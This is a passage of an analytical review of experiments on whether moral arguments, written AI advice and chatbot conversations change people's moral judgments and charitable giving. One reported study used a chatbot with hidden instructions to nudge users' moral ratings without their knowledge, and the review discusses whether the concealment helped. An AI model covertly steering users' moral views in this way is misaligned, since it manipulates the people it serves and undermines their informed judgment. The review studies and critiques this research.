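The contest did not include a deliberately weak argument or a bare recommendation. Julius Hege's entry came closest to a recommendation, since he mainly reported that ethicists, the major religions and the public all approve of charity. It raised the average gift by $0.74, about half as much as the winner did. Some of the winner's effect could therefore come from reminding readers that giving is admirable, though Hege also mentioned what $10 can buy.

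### Which arguments raised the most

To find out what the successful arguments had in common, the researchers later tested 90 of the submissions on about 9,000 people. Schwitzgebel's *what types of argument convince people* (2024) gives the average gift for arguments with and without each of twenty features. Some of the results were:

| Feature of the argument | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
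| Mentions children | $3.76 | $3.26 |
| Stresses how much a dollar does for the poor | $3.65 | $3.25 |
| Cites the views of experts | $3.47 | $3.39 |
| Answers specific counterarguments | $3.29 | $3.45 |
| Appeals to the reader's self-interest | $3.22 | $3.49 |

The features overlapped, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of any one. *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, by Schwitzgebel, Kirstan Brodie, Jason Nemirow and Cushman, gives a fuller analysis, in which arguments did better if they mentioned children, the specific effects of a donation, or large benefits at low cost. Answering counterarguments and pointing out that all persons count equally were among the less useful features.

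Aid's large benefits and low cost are a good reason to give, but these are facts that most people would accept on hearing them. Singer's conclusion is so demanding because of the moral premise that all people have equal worth, and mentioning that premise did little to increase donations.

Six of the arguments began with the reader's reaction to someone close, such as their own child, and extended it to similar people far away. These brought in $3.85 on average, compared with $3.38 for the rest. Schwitzgebel had expected this from reading the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi, and Campbell and Kumar's theory of consistency reasoning would also predict it. The result is suggestive at most, because there were only six such arguments and two of them were the contest winner and the best performer among the 90.

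The best-performing argument averaged $4.88. Alex Garinther had adapted it from the drowning-child text that Lindauer and colleagues used, adding capital letters, a promise that reading on "will change you" and a claim that even $5 can save a life by buying a mosquito net. That claim is misleading, because a net can save a life but rarely does. Lindauer and colleagues cite an estimate of about $3,340 per malaria death prevented, or one death prevented for roughly every 670 gifts of $5. Since the most successful of the 90 arguments relied partly on a misleading premise, its success is weak evidence about whether people respond to good reasons in particular. Its lead is also probably inflated. With about 100 readers per argument, chance alone would put the best of 90 equally effective arguments about $0.75 above the average, which is half of the actual lead.

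None of these experiments followed up with participants. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, a philosophy teacher recalls that Singer's essay convinced several students to give, but that those the teacher later asked had stopped after the semester ended. The teacher suspects that the argument demands more than most people can sustain. This is only an anecdote, but it concerns lasting behavior, which a single decision about a $10 bonus can't show.

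### When an argument weakens an intuition and replaces it with nothing

An argument can also reduce giving. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, studied the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to one particular person than to many people described by statistics. They paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 for a survey and then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. Some saw a picture and description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and others read figures about hunger in Africa. Half of each group first read a short lesson saying that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics.

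| | Rokia | Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people more consistent, but only by halving gifts to Rokia. Gifts to the statistical victims rose by nine cents, which is indistinguishable from no change.

A second study tested whether people had taken the word "more" as a hint that they were giving too much to victims like Rokia. Half the participants instead read that people react less strongly to statistics, and gifts stayed low under both wordings. A third study left out the lesson but showed some people the hunger statistics alongside Rokia's picture. They gave $1.43 on average, compared with $2.38 from people who saw Rokia alone.

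Small and colleagues point out that consistency doesn't require any particular level of generosity. Someone who comes to think that Rokia and the unnamed children matter equally can give $2.83 to either cause, or $1.17, or nothing. Similarly, a reader of a valid argument can stay consistent by rejecting a premise instead of accepting the conclusion. An argument for impartiality may persuade a reader that their sympathy for one child is arbitrary, but the reader may then drop that sympathy instead of extending it to everyone else.

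Singer's pond argument, that distance is irrelevant, is unlikely to persuade anyone to let the nearby child drown, because people are too sure of their duty to save that child. People give to Rokia on impulse and don't think they owe the gift to anyone, so they are more easily talked out of it. The lesson also didn't include a recommendation to give more to the unnamed children. When Lindauer and colleagues combined Aisha's photograph with an argument for giving, gifts did not fall significantly, whichever came first.

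The effect that the lesson supposedly removed may not exist. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the work with a larger sample and found no advantage for the identified victim. According to the FORRT atlas's entry for *Sympathy and callousness*, the confidence interval for the effect ran from zero to 0.3 per cent of the variation in gifts. The figure was 6 per cent in the original experiment with the lesson. *The elusive power of the individual victim* also reports no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many, and UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* says that the effect did not hold up in field experiments.

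Maier and colleagues asked about hypothetical gifts, whereas participants in the Pennsylvania study had five real one-dollar bills to give, so the replication doesn't rule out an effect on real giving. It also provides little evidence about the lesson's effect, since a lesson cannot remove a preference that participants don't have. An argument could in principle merely remove a generous intuition, but the best-known evidence that this happens is now weak.

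### How ethicists behave

Arguments may need more time to affect conduct than the few minutes it takes to read a page of text. Professional ethicists have spent years on them. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other departments in the United States about their moral views and their conduct. The topics included eating meat, giving to charity, voting, donating blood and organs, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with one's mother. For some of these, the researchers could check the answers against direct evidence of what people did.

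The usual summary, as in *Can Philosophy Make People Generous?* (2020), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, is that ethics professors are no more ethical than other professors. On charity, the details are less tidy. Schwitzgebel gives these figures for donations that professors reported for 2008:

| | Gave nothing | Average share of income among those who gave |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 4% | 3.7% |
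| Other philosophers | 10% | 2.6% |
| Professors in other departments | 6% | 3.6% |

Ethicists appear to give more to charity than other philosophers, but about as much as professors in other fields. The right comparison depends on how much ethicists would have given if they had never studied ethics, which nobody knows. If they would have given as much as other philosophers, studying ethics may have raised their giving by two fifths, but if they would have given as much as professors of chemistry or history, it had almost no effect.

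People choose to become ethicists, which creates a self-selection problem. They may do so because they are unusually conscientious, because they have trouble behaving well and want to understand why, or because they enjoy arguing. If ethics attracts conscientious people, the figures overstate the benefit of studying it, and if it attracts people with weak moral habits, a real improvement might not show up. A survey at one point in time can't separate these possibilities, and the charity figures are self-reported.

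Ethicists also read arguments on both sides. Most philosophers reject Singer's conclusion about famine, so an ethicist who gives 3.7 per cent of their income to charity may be living as they think they should. Conduct is more informative when ethicists' stated views differ from other people's, as they do about meat. Schwitzgebel and Rust found that ethicists were much more likely than professors outside philosophy to say that eating meat is morally bad, but not detectably less likely to have eaten it at their last evening meal. Ethicists also did not generally live by their stated views more closely than others did. The link between view and conduct was strongest among ethicists for voting and weakest among them for charity.

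Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey in German-speaking countries in 2019. Ethicists again reported behaving no better than other professors on most topics, and on some they held more lenient views. The exception was eating meat, which ethicists condemned more strongly than other professors did and reported doing less. This could mean that years of argument eventually change what some people eat, or that people who already avoid meat are drawn to ethics.

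The American results about meat resemble those from Riverside, where students who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical still bought meat in about a third of their larger purchases. Self-selection is less of a problem here because the comparison is between what the same people say and what they do. Whatever led these ethicists to condemn meat, many of them still ate it. Lindauer's participants showed nearly the reverse pattern, giving somewhat more money without feeling any more obliged to give.

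## Experiments on written moral advice from AI

None of the charity experiments gave anyone a recommendation to donate without an argument for it, so they can't show how much the argument added. Experiments on AI advice can easily make this comparison, because a chatbot usually answers a moral question with a verdict and a few sentences of argument. A researcher can show some people the full answer and others only the verdict.

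Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, point out that a good reason can persuade you even if it comes from someone you distrust. So if a recommendation with reasons changes more minds than the recommendation alone, the reasons account for the extra changes. If both change equally many minds, the adviser did not need to give reasons, but some readers may still have been persuaded by them instead of deferring. Suppose a bare recommendation would change the minds of 40 readers in 100, and the argument alone, without an adviser's name, would change 30. If those 30 are all among the 40, the full advice also changes 40 minds, so the comparison shows no effect of reasons even though they could have persuaded 30 people by themselves. A bare recommendation can also remind readers of reasons they already know.

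### Advice about the footbridge

Most people think it is wrong to push a stranger off a footbridge to save five others from a runaway trolley, so advice to push is counterintuitive. In *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) showed American adults a piece of advice and then asked them whether pushing was right.

The advice came from two answers that ChatGPT gave in December 2022, soon after its release, when it sometimes recommended sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes opposed it. Each answer had one sentence with a clear verdict and several sentences of argument. The researchers made a shorter version of each by deleting the argument. They attributed each version to ChatGPT for some participants and to an unnamed moral adviser for others, which gave eight groups, one for each combination of verdict, form and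 adviser. The results cover 1,269 people, who took part in May 2023. The table shows how many of them thought it right to push.

| Adviser and form of advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, verdict only | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, verdict only | 78% | 19% |

The verdict had a large effect, but the researchers detected no effect from the argument. Averaged over the two advisers, the gap between people advised to push and people advised not to was 50 points with the argument and about 57 without it. A rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that the argument could have widened the gap by at most about three points and may well have narrowed it.

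How far the advice moved people is less certain, because no group judged the dilemma without advice. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 130 people in Japan about the footbridge before showing them any advice, and 27 per cent approved of pushing. If the Americans would have answered similarly, the advice not to push had almost no effect, while the advice to push changed the verdicts of nearly half the people who read it. That would be a much larger effect than any of the arguments about incest, meat or charity had.

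The figure is probably too high. The researchers counted only people who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. That left 681 people who had read advice to push and 588 who had read advice against it. If the groups started out equal, chance would produce such an imbalance only about one time in a hundred, so the check probably removed more people from one group than the other. People who ignored the advice may also have been more likely to misremember it, and excluding them would make the advice look more influential. Participants could also easily guess which answer the text was meant to encourage, just as easily from a bare recommendation as from a full argument.

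The footbridge dilemma is also poorly suited to testing whether reasons affect people's judgments. It already states how many lives are at stake, and most people feel the objection to using a person as a means without any help. To have an effect, a few sentences from an early chatbot would have had to add something new.

Krügel and colleagues think that people find dilemmas unpleasant, accept any advice to escape them, and justify their choice afterwards. They base this on how people who followed reasoned advice rated it and its source on a scale from 0 to 6. Those who thought the advice came from ChatGPT gave the adviser less moral authority than those who thought it came from the moral adviser (2.79 compared with 3.19), but found the advice more plausible (4.31 compared with 3.79), although the text was identical. The researchers infer that people who followed ChatGPT could not appeal to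 its authority, so they exaggerated how plausible its argument was.

A more mundane explanation is that people who see little authority in ChatGPT tend to follow its advice only if it seems plausible, so its followers are mostly people who found the advice plausible to begin with. Among all participants, plausibility ratings for the two advisers' advice differed by only about 0.2 points. The stronger evidence for the researchers' view is that adding an argument to ChatGPT's verdict raised its average plausibility from 3.29 to 3.95 without raising the number of people who followed it. The journal version, *Justification optional* (2026), says only that advice might offer people an easy escape.

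### The adviser's name and record

If people defer, it should matter whom they defer to. Landes and colleagues tested this with everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one, you have agreed to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, then discover you could get $300 online.

In their first experiment, 189 people in Britain read six such cases, each with four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each person saw either only altruistic advice or only selfish advice. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to "Frederick Shields", supposedly a philosopher with a PhD. People then answered on a slider from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic option). Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 14 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice, and the adviser's name made no detectable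 difference.

People rated the philosopher's advice as more reliable than ChatGPT's (57.6 against 51.1 on a 100-point scale), and when the advice was altruistic, they also rated the philosopher as more trustworthy. This fits surveys that find a general distrust of AI advisers. But the philosopher's advice did not influence people more than ChatGPT's did.

This evidence doesn't establish that the two advisers were equally persuasive. The sample of 189 people was too small to rule out that the adviser's name raised or lowered the effect of the advice by around ten points. The footbridge data are more precise and suggest that the name matters a little. In that dilemma, the gap between the two kinds of advice was roughly ten points wider for the moral adviser than for ChatGPT, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Krügel and colleagues tested the two verdicts separately and found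 no significant difference between the groups. But their earlier experiment, which used only reasoned advice, also found a wider gap for the moral adviser (55 points) than for ChatGPT (38 points). Labeling an adviser as AI probably reduces its influence somewhat, but much less than people's stated distrust would suggest.

People can learn little about an adviser's quality from a label, so Landes and colleagues also had people try an adviser themselves. In their second experiment, 490 people judged either the laptop case or a case about selling a faulty car, then asked a chatbot called AdviceAI about problems of their own choosing. AdviceAI was GPT-4o, instructed to be either useful or useless. When one person asked the useless version how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. On a scale from −50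 to 50, people rated the useful version's advice 38 on average and the useless version's −33.

AdviceAI then appeared to give participants advice on the case they had already judged, but everyone who was given the same verdict read the same text. Selfish advice moved people about 18 points towards the selfish option, whichever version they had been using. Altruistic advice moved people 6 points after the useful version and 11 after the useless one, and this difference could easily be due to chance.

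This doesn't seem like ordinary deference. People who adopt a view because an adviser holds it should be less swayed if the adviser has just recommended something absurd, such as interpretive dance. They may instead have weighed the reasons in the final piece of advice, as people can when an unreliable source makes a good point. Or almost any recommendation may move people a little when it appears just above the slider.

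### Good, absent and absurd reasons

The third experiment by Landes and colleagues was meant to distinguish between these possibilities. All 663 participants used the useful version of AdviceAI and then received selfish advice. In the laptop dilemma, the good reasons were that the extra $100 could pay for upgrades or education and that the uncle would likely understand. The advice without reasons recommended the higher price and then neutrally restated the dilemma, to make it as long as the advice with good reasons. The absurd reasons were that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated, and that fortune-telling squirrels had made predictions supporting the advice.

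The recommendation without reasons moved people 6.9 points towards the selfish option, while absurd reasons moved them 6.9 points away from it. Good reasons were not significantly more persuasive than no reasons. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice as long as it "seems good enough". On this view, readers check the advice for obvious nonsense and, if they find none, accept the verdict without weighing the case for it.

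The result is less clear than this conclusion suggests. The published averages imply that good reasons moved people by nearly 10 points, about three more than the bare recommendation did. A rough calculation puts the true difference anywhere from about −1 to 7 points, so reasons may have added nothing or doubled the effect. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of nearly nine points (a quarter of a standard deviation) in people's final answers. That is more than the effect of the bare recommendation, so the experiment could easily have missed a contribution from reasons that was large relative to that effect.

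The supposedly good reasons may also have been weak. Readers in the first experiment rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100 on average, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice, and the third experiment used only selfish advice. People tend to rate an argument lower when they dislike its conclusion, so these ratings are an imperfect measure of the arguments' quality. But the laptop text itself also gives reason to doubt the arguments. Most of it elaborates on the benefit of having another $100, and the version without reasons already mentioned both prices. The text's only reply to the obvious objection, that you made a promise to your uncle, is a guess that he won't mind.

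Altruistic advice would have allowed a fairer test. The researchers dropped it because selfish advice had moved people further in the second experiment, but most people already leaned towards the altruistic option, so they had less room to move that way. A better experiment would recruit people who plan to sell the laptop to the stranger, give half of them the argument about trust and the other half a bare recommendation to keep the promise, and test whether the argument changes more minds.

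One finding supports the researchers. People who read the good reasons were more likely to say that the advice contained good reasons, raised considerations they hadn't thought of, and made them rethink their answer. So they noticed the reasons, but moved only slightly further, if at all, than people who were given none. But such reports are poor evidence of what moved people. According to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*, 80 per cent of participants in the earlier footbridge experiment said that the advice had not influenced them, although their answers leaned towards it.

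Landes and colleagues had not predicted that the absurd reasons would backfire, and they advise caution about this result. The experiment had no group that judged the case twice without advice, so some of the movement could be drift. If people would have become a few points more altruistic the second time anyway, the absurd reasons pushed them away from the advice by less than 7 points, and the bare recommendation drew them toward it by more. The difference of about 14 points between the two groups is much more reliable, and it shows that most people were at least reading the text.

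Even the successful advice did not persuade people of the selfish conclusion. Among those who read good reasons or no reasons, the average answer fell from 25 to 17, which is still on the altruistic side. The experiment also had no group that received only a recommendation, without reasons, from the useless version of AdviceAI. Such a group would help a lot in explaining the change. If their answers moved as far as the others' did, the cause would have to be something like pressure to please or the power of suggestion, since they'd have neither reasons nor a credible adviser. If their answers didn't move, deference would be the better explanation.

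### Rule-based and utilitarian advice

Wolff's doctoral dissertation from the University of Regensburg, *What Should (A)I Do?* (2026), seems to contradict the footbridge results. In it, 1,168 people, most of them students, took part in an experiment with nine dilemmas. They received reasoned advice from ChatGPT, the same advice attributed to a human expert, or no advice. The advice for each dilemma was randomly either deontological or utilitarian. The main analysis covers eight of the dilemmas because nearly everyone gave the same answer to the ninth.

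Deontological advice multiplied the odds of a deontological choice by 1.75 when it came from the AI and by 1.78 when it came from the human expert. For a typical person and dilemma, this raises the probability of that choice from about 42 per cent without advice to 56 per cent with it. Utilitarian advice from the AI barely changed the odds (odds ratio 0.98, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.80 to 1.21). In the footbridge experiment, by contrast, people were far more likely to approve of the utilitarian option after ChatGPT had recommended it.

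Wolff suggests that an argument for sacrificing someone provokes resistance by drawing attention to the harm, whereas a bare recommendation does not. The footbridge data can be used to test this because they include both forms. Approval of pushing was lower with an argument than without one, by 7 points for ChatGPT and 3 for the moral adviser, but these differences could easily be due to chance. At least 70 per cent still approved after reading the argument, so resistance to arguments can explain only a small part of the conflict between the two experiments.

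Differences between the dilemmas probably explain more. Wolff did not include the footbridge dilemma. In one dilemma, you can divert deadly fumes from a room with three patients to a room with one. In another, you can throw a dying passenger out of an overloaded lifeboat, and in a third, you can kill a fellow hostage so that eight children escape. About three quarters of the people who received no advice chose the utilitarian option in each case, so deontological advice could change many more people's answers than utilitarian advice could. For these participants, the deontological verdicts were the counterintuitive ones. So in both experiments, advice had most of its effect when it recommended a verdict that most people would otherwise reject.

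That cannot fully explain the result, because 61 per cent of the people without advice refused to kill their eldest son to save the rest of their family, so utilitarian advice could have changed many answers. The texts were also weak. Wolff asked ChatGPT for cautious wording, and the advice about the hostage begins by calling it a difficult dilemma with no easy answer, whereas the footbridge advice included a clear verdict. Some of the advice labelled utilitarian was hardly utilitarian. Participants asked to give €200 for medical aid to poor people abroad read that it might be more responsible to keep the money for their own emergencies, which is nearly the opposite of what Singer argues. Another text defended cheating on one's taxes because the savings might help one's business. Two of the eight cases, whether to travel by train or by bus and whether to take a scenic road, had no real moral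 content.

The choice of comparison group may also have hidden an effect of the utilitarian advice. People in that group read nothing in place of the advice, while everyone else read an extra paragraph about the dilemma. Gawronski and his colleagues found that people seem to become more sensitive to moral norms when they think harder about their reasons. If the extra paragraph had this effect, it would have pushed its readers towards the deontological option, which could have cancelled out the persuasive effect of the utilitarian advice. Adding a group that read a neutral paragraph would settle this. Without one, the safest figure is the difference of about 14 points between people who read deontological advice and people who read utilitarian advice from the same AI.

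Wolff found less of an asymmetry in everyday conflicts. Across twenty of them, both altruistic and selfish advice changed people's choices. In another of the dissertation's experiments, people received advice after deciding. They were much less likely to keep their decision if the advice opposed it, especially if they had made a utilitarian choice in a sacrificial dilemma. None of the dissertation's experiments on sacrificial dilemmas compared the full advice with a recommendation without reasons, so they can't show whether the reasons mattered.

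### Counterarguments from a later model

In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, few people changed their decision after reading reasons against it. Tamura and colleagues had more success changing people's minds with GPT-4o. They asked 56 students and 74 people aged 65 or over about the footbridge and switch versions of the trolley problem. An experimenter then reminded participants of their answers and played videos of ChatGPT writing five-point counterarguments. Participants read each counterargument aloud and judged the case again.

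Thirty-seven per cent reversed their verdict on the footbridge dilemma and 32 per cent on the switch dilemma. When nobody tried to persuade anyone, 14 per cent of verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas crossed the midpoint over about a week, so random variation explains only part of these reversals.

These totals include both people who came to accept pushing and people who came to reject it. Of the 130 participants, 35 had approved of pushing and 95 had not, and 48 reversed their verdict. The number who switched to approving was therefore between 13, if all 35 who had approved also changed their minds, and 48, if none of them did. That is between 14 and 51 per cent of the people who had rejected the counterintuitive conclusion a few minutes earlier.

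That range runs from unremarkable to extraordinary. Participants were also under more pressure than in an online survey, because they had to read the case against their own view aloud with an experimenter present. Tamura and colleagues had no group that learned only that ChatGPT disagreed, and none that judged the dilemmas twice without a counterargument.

People who had found a dilemma difficult were more likely to reverse their verdict on it. In the switch dilemma, people who were less confident in their first answer were also more likely to reverse it. Trust in AI and experience with chatbots did not predict reversals in either dilemma. This pattern fits persuasion by reasons, since an argument should matter most to someone who is unsure, but it fits equally well with the idea that people accept any way out of a hard choice. Among the older participants, those who changed their minds about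 the footbridge scored lower on most of the cognitive tests. They may have relied on ChatGPT to think for them, or they may have found it harder to answer an argument they still doubted.

This experiment and those by Landes and colleagues appeared in 2026 but used a model from 2024. Much stronger models have since replaced it, and a fair comparison between good reasons and no reasons requires a model that argues better. ChatGPT had also stopped taking sides on the trolley problem by the time Krügel and colleagues wrote up their results, so a researcher who wants its advice on the footbridge case today may have to ask it to argue for one side.

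All of these experiments recorded people's answers within minutes of the advice. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), a study of AI's influence over several weeks, points out that a short-lived change is hard to tell apart from outward compliance. A recommendation without reasons might change people's answers as much as a full argument does after five minutes, but less after a month, when people have forgotten who advised them but can still recall a good reason.

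## Experiments on conversations with AI about moral questions

Unlike a page of written advice, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. Mercier and Sperber expect good reasons to have the most effect in this kind of exchange. Researchers have tested live conversations with AI on moral dilemmas, everyday wrongs, political issues and gifts to charity. Some questioned people again weeks or months later, so their results are better evidence about lasting attitudes than those of the experiments on written advice.

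### Twenty dilemmas with a deontological or utilitarian chatbot

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Pengzhao Lyu, Yeun Joon Kim and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to argue from either deontological or utilitarian principles. First, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned each person one of the two chatbots, and people discussed each dilemma with it before judging that dilemma again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas a third time, alone. The discussions were short, with about two and a half exchanges per dilemma.

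The researchers scored the answers by process dissociation, a method that Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013. Like the method in Gawronski's experiments on reflection, it separates respect for the rule against harm from concern for consequences. Ten of the dilemmas describe a harmful act that does more good than harm, and the other ten describe similar acts that don't. A utilitarian accepts the harmful act only in the first ten, while someone who strictly follows the rule rejects it in all 20.

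The method assumes that people go by consequences with probability U. When they don't, they follow the rule against harm with probability D, and otherwise they accept the harm. This gives two equations:

P(reject harm when it does not pay) = U + (1 − U) × D

P(reject harm when it pays) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting one from the other gives U, and then D follows:

U = P(reject harm when it does not pay) − P(reject harm when it pays)

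D = P(reject harm when it pays) / (1 − U)

Suppose a person rejects nine of the ten harms that don't produce a better overall outcome and six of the ten that do. Then U is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and D is 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. If the person later rejects only three of the harms that produce a better outcome, and still rejects nine of the others, U doubles to 0.6, while D falls only to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. Under this method, most of the change counts as greater concern for consequences, and little as weaker adherence to a rule against harm.

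D is undefined for a perfect utilitarian, because U is then 1 and the formula gives zero divided by zero. The researchers therefore excluded one such person from this experiment and four from a later one. If the utilitarian chatbot made these people perfect utilitarians, excluding them slightly understates its effect.

The table shows the average scores, standardised so that zero is about average for the whole experiment.

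| Score and chatbot | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score, utilitarian chatbot | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Utilitarian score, deontological chatbot | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Deontological score, deontological chatbot | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological score, utilitarian chatbot | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |

Each chatbot raised the score that matched its principles and left the other score roughly unchanged. The two groups' utilitarian scores differed by 0.98 standard deviations straight after the conversations and by 0.73 two weeks later. For deontological scores, the gap fell from 0.90 to 0.53. A gap of 0.73 means that a random person who had talked to the utilitarian chatbot would have a higher utilitarian score than a random person from the other group about 70 per cent of the time.

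These effects are much larger than those of any printed argument about incest or charity, but the gaps are between groups whose chatbots pushed them in opposite directions. The first experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show exactly how far each chatbot moved people. Both groups answered the same questions three times, so practice, boredom and regression to the mean should have affected them equally, which rules these out as explanations for the gap.

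A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a group that judged the dilemmas without AI. Compared with that group, people who had used the utilitarian chatbot scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on the utilitarian measure, and people who had used the deontological chatbot scored 0.77 higher on the deontological one. Using a chatbot that favors one moral view therefore seems to shift people's judgments toward that view by about 0.7 standard deviations in the short run. Some of this effect could come from simply discussing the dilemmas, because the group without AI had nobody to talk to. A chatbot that discussed the dilemmas neutrally would have made a better comparison.

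### Persistence with the same dilemmas

Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants had internalised the arguments, because mere compliance should have faded within two weeks. But participants judged the same dilemmas in the second and third sessions. Someone who remembered their earlier answer could have repeated it to be consistent, without having adopted a principle.

Participants repeating their earlier answers may also have inflated the delayed effect in Horne and colleagues' counterexample experiment. The chatbot experiment used a two-week gap partly to reduce the influence of memory, which probably helped. But participants had spent time discussing the dilemmas, which makes them easier to remember than most survey questions.

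A person could also remember a good argument about one dilemma and still accept it. This would lastingly change their view of that case, but not necessarily what the researchers call moral inclination. New dilemmas at the third session would have shown whether people could apply the principle to a case the chatbot had never discussed.

The researchers also suggest that utilitarian changes last longer than deontological ones, because only the deontological decline was statistically significant. The two declines were 0.16 and 0.23 points, and by a rough calculation, chance could easily produce a difference that small.

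### From dilemmas to policies

The second experiment tested whether the effect spread to new questions, but only immediately afterward. After the dilemmas, people rated 11 proposed laws, including a right to abortion, the death penalty, compulsory organ donation and a ban on most private gun ownership. The deontological chatbot raised people's deontological scores, and people with higher scores were less willing to vote for the proposals. The researchers estimate that, by raising these scores, the chatbot lowered willingness to vote for each proposal by between 0.22 and 0.50 points on a seven-point scale. They found no such effect on any proposal for the utilitarian chatbot.

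These estimates come from a mediation analysis, which multiplies the chatbot's effect on the score by the relationship between the score and people's policy views. Random assignment makes only the first of these a causal estimate. Religious people, for example, might both reject harm in dilemmas and oppose abortion, which would create a relationship even if raising someone's score with a chatbot didn't change their policy views. The deontological chatbot also lowered utilitarian scores in this experiment, which could have affected policy views separately.

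It's odd that one principle should turn people against both gun control and the death penalty. The researchers' explanation is that passing a new law is an act, and people who think deontologically judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions, so they prefer to leave the law alone. A more mundane possibility is that people who had just called a long series of acts inappropriate kept saying no. Asking whether to keep the current law would distinguish these explanations, because a preference for the status quo should then produce more yes answers.

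### A chatbot that always argued towards the middle

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied milder wrongs. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight events were, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). In one event, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. In another, a teacher hits a student on the hand with a ruler for falling asleep.

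After rating an event, each person talked for five minutes with a chatbot built on a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. Four of the conversations were about the event, and four were about neutral subjects, such as whether the person preferred dogs or cats. People then rated the event again, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

The chatbot had hidden instructions to argue for a stricter view if someone had rated an event below 5, and for leniency if the rating was above 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. To argue for a stricter view, it brought up foreseeable harm or irreversible consequences. To argue for leniency, it brought up the motives of the person being judged or the pressure they were under. The averages below are for the 26 people who had conversations of every kind and returned for the follow-up.

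| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Neutral subject | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

None of these averages crossed the midpoint, so people mostly moderated their verdicts instead of reversing them. More seriously, the chatbot always pushed people in the direction that regression to the mean would have moved their ratings anyway. The flat averages after neutral conversations don't rule out regression as the explanation, because they combine low and high first ratings. If half the ratings rose from 3 to 4 and the other half fell from 8 to 7, the average would stay at 5.5.

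Regression to the mean could explain about two thirds of the lasting shift towards strictness and all of the shift towards leniency in this group, if ratings two weeks apart correlated at 0.66, the figure Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found for sacrificial dilemmas over about a week. People's first ratings of all eight events averaged about 6.1. Without any persuasion, ratings that started at 3.2 should then rise to 6.1 + 0.66 × (3.2 − 6.1) ≈ 4.2, and ratings that started at 7.5 should fall to 7.0. Among all 47 people who returned, the lenient shift was slightly larger, from 7.5 to 6.8.

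Teng and colleagues answer this objection in their supplement by splitting the events from the neutral conversations by whether people first rated them above or below 5. Over the five minutes of conversation, ratings moved significantly only when the chatbot had argued about the event. The difference from the matching neutral events was clearly significant for strictness (p = 0.008) and barely significant for leniency (p = 0.045). This is decent evidence that the chatbot had an immediate effect.

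Their reply works less well for the two-week result. Between the second and third ratings, people came to see events they had rated above 5 before a neutral conversation as significantly less immoral, although nobody had argued about them. Ratings of events that the chatbot had argued about stayed roughly the same. The researchers take this as a sign that persuasion lasted, but it also means that the difference between the two groups of events shrank. It is fairer to compare the total change from the first rating to the third, and by that measure much of the chatbot's advantage over neutral conversation may have disappeared.

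The claim that the effect grew stronger over two weeks appears to rest on a mistake in the effect sizes. When the same people take part in both conditions, dividing the t value by the square root of the number of people gives an effect size. (This version of d divides by the spread of the differences within people instead of the spread of their scores, so it isn't comparable with the figures from the previous experiment.) For the overall index of persuasion, this gives 0.49 straight after the conversation and 0.31 two weeks later, which is a decline, but the printed values are 0.18 and 0.41.

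Most of the printed d values match the standard deviation of the changes, which is the number to divide the average change by to get d. For the shift towards strictness, for example, the paper gives a d of 1.58 at first and 2.27 at follow-up. Dividing the average changes by these numbers gives 0.79 and 0.65, which also fit the printed p-values much better. The rise from 1.58 to 2.27 therefore means that the variation in how much people changed grew over the two weeks.

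The same chatbot could move people in either direction, depending only on where they started. It offered real considerations but chose them to support a target conclusion, so people who became more lenient hadn't necessarily heard the better arguments. Their views on punishment also changed little, and an immediate difference in the overall punishment index was gone two weeks later.

People rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them. The ratings can't establish that, since a person can notice persuasion and still like the persuader. But hiding the aim may have helped the chatbot. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive.

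### Conversation compared with a written argument

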